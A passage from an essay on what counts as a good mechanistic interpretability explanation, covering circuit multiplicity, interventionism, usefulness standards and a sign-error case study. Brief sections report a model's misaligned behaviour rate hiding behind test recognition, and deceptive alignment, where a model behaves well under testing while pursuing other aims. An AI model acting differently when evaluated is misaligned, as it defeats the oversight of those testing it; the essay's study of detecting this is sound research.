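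- Circuit first: they tried every part of the network as a stand-alone circuit, kept those that computed XOR perfectly, and looked for ways to read each neuron as a gate. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 readings each, or about 45,500 explanations.
- Algorithm first: they started from a formula for XOR and looked for neurons that behaved like its gates under intervention. If they gave the neurons the activations from a different input, the output had to change as the formula predicted. They tried only two formulas by hand and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each formula.

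A neuron can be interpreted in more than one way. For example, its activation might be 0 when neither of its two inputs is on, 1 when one is on, and 2 when both are. The neuron is an OR gate if we count any activation above 0.5 as "true", but an AND gate if we count only activations above 1.5.

When Méloux and colleagues increased the neurons per hidden layer from two to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search (excluding networks for which they found none). No network had exactly one circuit-first explanation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one algorithm-first match. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. They found 3,209 perfect circuits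 in its last few layers, and the earlier layers were too large to search.

Some of this multiplicity arises because the circuit-first search required only that a circuit reproduce the output, which is faithfulness without completeness or minimality. The imaginary model with chains A and B has 14 circuits that pass this test perfectly, since any set of components containing an intact chain reproduces the output. Only one of the 14, A and B together without z, is also complete and minimal. Stricter tests would therefore rule out many circuits, but the number of subsets to try when checking completeness grows exponentially with the size of the circuit. Choosing the smallest circuit is not a good substitute, because the choice between A and B in the imaginary model would be arbitrary, and Méloux and colleagues found that it did not single out one explanation in theirs.

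Whether it is a defect to have several explanations left depends on whether they predict different results for any possible experiment. The OR and AND readings do, so both remain only because nobody has done the experiment that would decide between them. If later neurons use the activation as the output of an OR gate, raising it from 1 to 2 should not change the final output, but if they use it as the output of an AND gate, it should. If both thresholds matter, the neuron is counting its inputs and neither reading is adequate.

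Other explanations may predict the same result for every experiment. Méloux and colleagues give the example of the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. Physicists lose nothing by keeping both, and researchers would lose nothing by keeping two equivalent accounts of a network.

The 159 algorithm-first matches are harder to classify, since they had already passed the intervention tests. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they name different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different neurons. This seems too strict, because each match is a claim only about what happens when someone changes particular neurons, so two matches can both be true of one network. A researcher who finds one match can therefore say that the network contains these gates, but not that they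 are the only way it computes XOR.

These networks are tiny, and a language model must handle far more than four inputs, which might rule out more of the competing explanations. Méloux and colleagues accept this but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why. Circuit searches in language models do return different connections from one run to the next, although Makou and colleagues found that the resulting circuits were largely interchangeable.

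### Rival standards

Researchers disagree about what an explanation has to achieve. Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* sets the most demanding goal, to understand fully how networks work. Gao measures progress by whether circuits are becoming simpler while remaining rigorously faithful, so an explanation has to reproduce the network's computation. Gao also argues that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on.

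Another standard is whether an explanation predicts new cases, which Wang and colleagues also tested. Their circuit finds the right name by detecting which one appears twice, so they expected the model to do worse when both did. They added a sentence that mentioned Mary a second time before John handed over the milk. The model then preferred "John" 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the original sentences and 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated "John" instead. This control shows that the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. But the researchers concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit. They also noticed that some heads now attended to the second "Mary", which their account did not cover, so it predicted the failure correctly without fully describing how it happens.

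Interventionism, an approach associated with James Woodward, connects explanation with manipulation. Millière and Buckner apply it to language models in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*. On this view, X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probability of Y, while everything else stays fixed. A mechanistic explanation shows where a change would make a difference, because it names the parts, what they do and how they are organised. Millière and Buckner contrast this with redescriptions, such as the claim that a model is only predicting the next token or multiplying matrices. That claim is true, but it doesn't show how the model's causes are organised, and they call the mistake of thinking it does the re-description fallacy.

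Interventionism requires only that some change to X would change Y. A cause can meet this condition and still be useless to an engineer, who wants a change that works nearly every time, at a reasonable strength, without damaging anything else. So a good explanation in the interventionist sense does not need to give control, although interventionism is often taken to mean that it does.

People often want a contrastive explanation, one that covers why one thing happened instead of a particular alternative. The score in the indirect-object study is contrastive, since it is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". The circuit therefore explains why GPT-2 small gives "Mary" a higher logit than "John", but not why it produces a name at all when "him" or "the" would also be grammatical. The method excluded that second question, because the replacement averages preserved whatever the sentences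 had in common, including the signal that a name should come next. This is a reasonable choice, but two researchers who ask about different alternatives may need different circuits for the same sentence, without either circuit being wrong.

### Usefulness as a standard

A final group of researchers judges an explanation by whether it is useful for a purpose. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had moved away from complete reverse engineering, partly because of disappointing progress. The team now chooses a goal that matters for the safety of future systems and measures progress on a "proxy task", a concrete problem in today's models. It tries the simplest methods first, including prompting, and develops more complex ones only if those fail.

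Its leading example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, but mainly because the model had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for test awareness, made from a single pair of contrasting prompts, the rate rose to about 8%. They understood little about what was happening inside the model, but Google DeepMind wrote that "partial understanding sufficed".

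This was enough to show that the 0% was misleading. But treating the 8% as the model's true rate assumes that the vector removed awareness of the test and did not cause bad behaviour in some other way. The team describes ruling out such side effects as a core difficulty. A result can therefore be useful without a full explanation, but still depend on at least one explanatory claim being true.

Google DeepMind's experience with sparse autoencoders is a better argument for its approach. The team spent much of 2024 on them, largely improving how accurately they reconstructed activations for a given level of sparsity, but it is hard to say what a somewhat smaller error tells us about a model. The researchers learned more when they predicted that classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar data, and found that they mostly did not. The team also accepts proxy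 tasks that test understanding, such as predicting which minimal change to a prompt will stop a behaviour. For these tasks, judging an explanation by its usefulness is the same as judging it by whether it predicts new cases.

In 2026, Orgad, Barez and colleagues, in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, proposed judging interpretability work by whether it informs actions with aims outside interpretability. They grade it on how concretely it specifies an action and how well experiments support that action. Their checklist asks researchers to:

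- define the problem they want to solve;
- identify who would act on the result;
- propose a specific action;
- carry it out and measure the effect;
- use large models and realistic data;
- show that the action beats prompting or fine-tuning, works in other settings, leaves other abilities intact, and comes with an explanation its audience can use.

Orgad and colleagues rate the indirect-object circuit low on both concreteness and validation, though they regard such exploratory work as essential. They also distinguish understandability from faithfulness, since an explanation can describe a model accurately without helping a doctor decide whether to trust the model's diagnosis.

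The usual reply is that usefulness is not the same as understanding. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 blog post, yogesh describes two scoreboards, one for learning how a model works and one for improving a chosen metric. The post argues that the second tends to take over. Internal methods require more resources than prompting but have to beat it on the same metric, so the research that survives is the research that improved the metric. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind makes the converse point that insights can be true without being useful.

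Both points are correct and are a good reason to report the two kinds of result separately, but they give less support to yogesh's conclusion that researchers should commit to one or the other. A single experiment can show that an edit reduces a harmful behaviour and use a matched control to test whether it did so for the proposed reason.

*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) rejects the demand for usefulness more directly. Galileo had no practical reason to point a telescope at the sky, and Bau thinks researchers should likewise study what thinking is, even if the answer has no practical use. Orgad and colleagues reply that they don't disagree, since they want the field to keep track of practical results but don't require them of every project. The dispute is then mostly about how to divide effort, and resolving it wouldn't show whether a given explanation is correct.

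### Is only the whole computation faithful?

Holtzman and Tan make a more radical objection to faithfulness as a standard. They argue that the only faithful explanation of an output is the complete graph of the computation that produced it, which everyone agrees would be useless. They conclude that mechanistic researchers overemphasise faithfulness and neglect practical value.

They are right about the complete graph. Millière and Buckner say something similar about a full mathematical description of a language model. Like the whole model in the imaginary example, such a description would pass the tests of faithfulness and completeness perfectly, and a computer could use it to reproduce the output exactly. But it would not help a person predict the next answer, and nobody could use it to answer a contrastive question, because it doesn't identify which of billions of operations made the difference.

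The word "only" is the weak step in Holtzman and Tan's argument, which treats any loss from simplifying as total. An account can leave things out and still be faithful if what it omits makes little difference to the behaviour. A few lines of trigonometry described the small modular-addition network almost completely. The three-step account of GPT-2 small loses more, since the circuit behind it falls 13% short of the model's score and can diverge much further when parts are missing. In both cases, researchers could measure what they lost by simplifying.

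A broader worry is that explanations become more complex as models get larger. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, by Christopher Potts, describes a sceptical position on which faithful explanations of increasingly complex systems eventually become too complex to be useful. There is little direct evidence either way. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found that only a few heads directly affected the answer, but not all of them attended to the two names, so the mechanism may be more complicated.

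Giving up faithfulness would also remove the main protection against explanations that are easy to follow but false. Claude's description of carrying the one is much more accessible than a description of two parallel paths through hundreds of features, but it would be a poor guide to where the model's arithmetic might fail. Holtzman and Tan value prompting partly because it produces accessible explanations from which hypotheses can be developed. That is a good reason to begin with such explanations, but the hypotheses still have to be right about whatever is being asked.

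### Applying the standards to sign errors

Agarwal and colleagues' study of sign errors is a useful test because its explanation does well on some standards and badly on others.

| Standard | How the explanation does |
| --- | --- |
| Reproduces the computation | Unproven. Nobody ran the late layers as a stand-alone circuit. |
| Predicts new cases | Partly. Most predictions about interventions on held-out errors came true, but the account cannot say which problems a model will get wrong. |
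| Enables control | Partly. In four of five models, researchers could turn many minus signs into plus signs, but not correct the errors selectively. |
| Answers a contrastive question | It helps to explain why the model wrote minus and not plus, but not why it wrote the wrong sign and not the right one. |
| Is useful | Not as a repair, since the edit destroyed most of Llama's correct minus signs on determinants. It is useful as a warning to people who plan to edit models at located sites. |

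The contrastive row matters most. Agarwal and colleagues compared minus with plus throughout, so their method was suited to explaining why a model wrote a minus. But the late layers they found write correct signs in much the same way, and something present in both correct and incorrect solutions cannot by itself explain the difference between them. They list as an open question whether any direction in the activations separates a correct minus from a wrong one.

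A better comparison would hold the written sign fixed. Researchers could take two expansions in which the model wrote a minus, once correctly and once incorrectly, and look for the earliest activation whose replacement makes the model write a plus only in the incorrect one. They would then be looking for the cause of the error, which is a different behaviour from writing a sign and may have a different location.

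The study also shows why an explanation can be good even if it gives poor control over the model. In the imaginary model, someone who knows about both chains will predict that disabling chain A changes nothing, so if the intervention has no effect, that is evidence for the explanation. Agarwal and colleagues explain Phi-4's resistance similarly, attributing it to about fifteen layers that all write the same sign, as well as to the model's large margins.

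For Phi, though, redundancy is a plausible explanation of why control fails, but not an established one. If fifteen layers jointly produce the sign, disabling all of them should make its lead collapse. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced the outputs of the fifteen most influential layers with averages, the lead on determinants fell by only 1.34 logits, from a median of 17.8. The use of averages may explain why the drop was so small. As in the indirect-object study, an average keeps whatever is common to all cases, so if these layers push towards minus nearly every time, most of the push would remain. A triple-strength subtraction at just two layers had moved the lead by 8.8 logits, which fits this interpretation. Removing the sign component itself from all fifteen layers, without substituting an average, would be a fairer test.

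### When a behavioural account is enough

A behavioural account is sufficient when researchers want to know which inputs lead to which outputs and can test the kinds of input they care about. Someone deciding whether to trust GPT-4 with an unusual shift cipher needs its accuracy figures for different shifts, and studying its attention heads would add little. Someone who needs correct determinants can have ordinary software check every sign without knowing where in the network the errors begin.

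Prompting alone cannot establish which mechanism a model uses when different mechanisms would produce the same answers on every prompt researchers can try. Millière and Buckner compare a model that has memorised its training data to a student who has found the answer key. Good marks do not distinguish this student from one who understands the subject. A new exam usually would, so researchers should first try better prompts, such as problems that cannot have been in the training data. Internal analysis becomes necessary when no such prompts are available, or when the model might behave differently because it is being tested.

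The second possibility is the main reason safety researchers give for studying a model's internals. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic work for AI safety, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that behavioural safety measures are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and testing while pursuing other aims. A behavioural account of such a model could be accurate for every test and still wrong about how the model behaves afterwards. This shows that behavioural evidence can be insufficient, but not that current internal methods provide the missing evidence. The survey lists when mechanistic understanding is necessary as an open problem.

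Some questions are about a model's internal state, and no set of the model's answers can replace measuring that state. For example, a model that wrongly writes a minus sign may have computed the correct plus sign before later layers overrode it, or it may never have computed the correct sign. Agarwal and colleagues favour the explanation that late layers determine the sign, because an earlier mistake carried forward should be visible in the middle layers, and they saw none there. But they used the logit lens, which can miss a sign determined earlier.

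Asking the model separately which sign belongs there would show whether it can work out the sign, but not whether it did so while writing the solution. To test that, researchers could use the three conditions for representation that Millière and Buckner take from the philosophical literature. The activations must carry information about the correct sign, that information must influence what the model writes, and it must be possible for the model to get the sign wrong. A probe can test the first condition, but the second requires an intervention, and the third requires cases in which the activations encode the wrong sign and the model writes that sign. If the model had worked out the right sign, the way to fix the error would be to weaken whatever overrides it. If it had not, weakening the late layers would only make the model write fewer minus signs, including correct ones.
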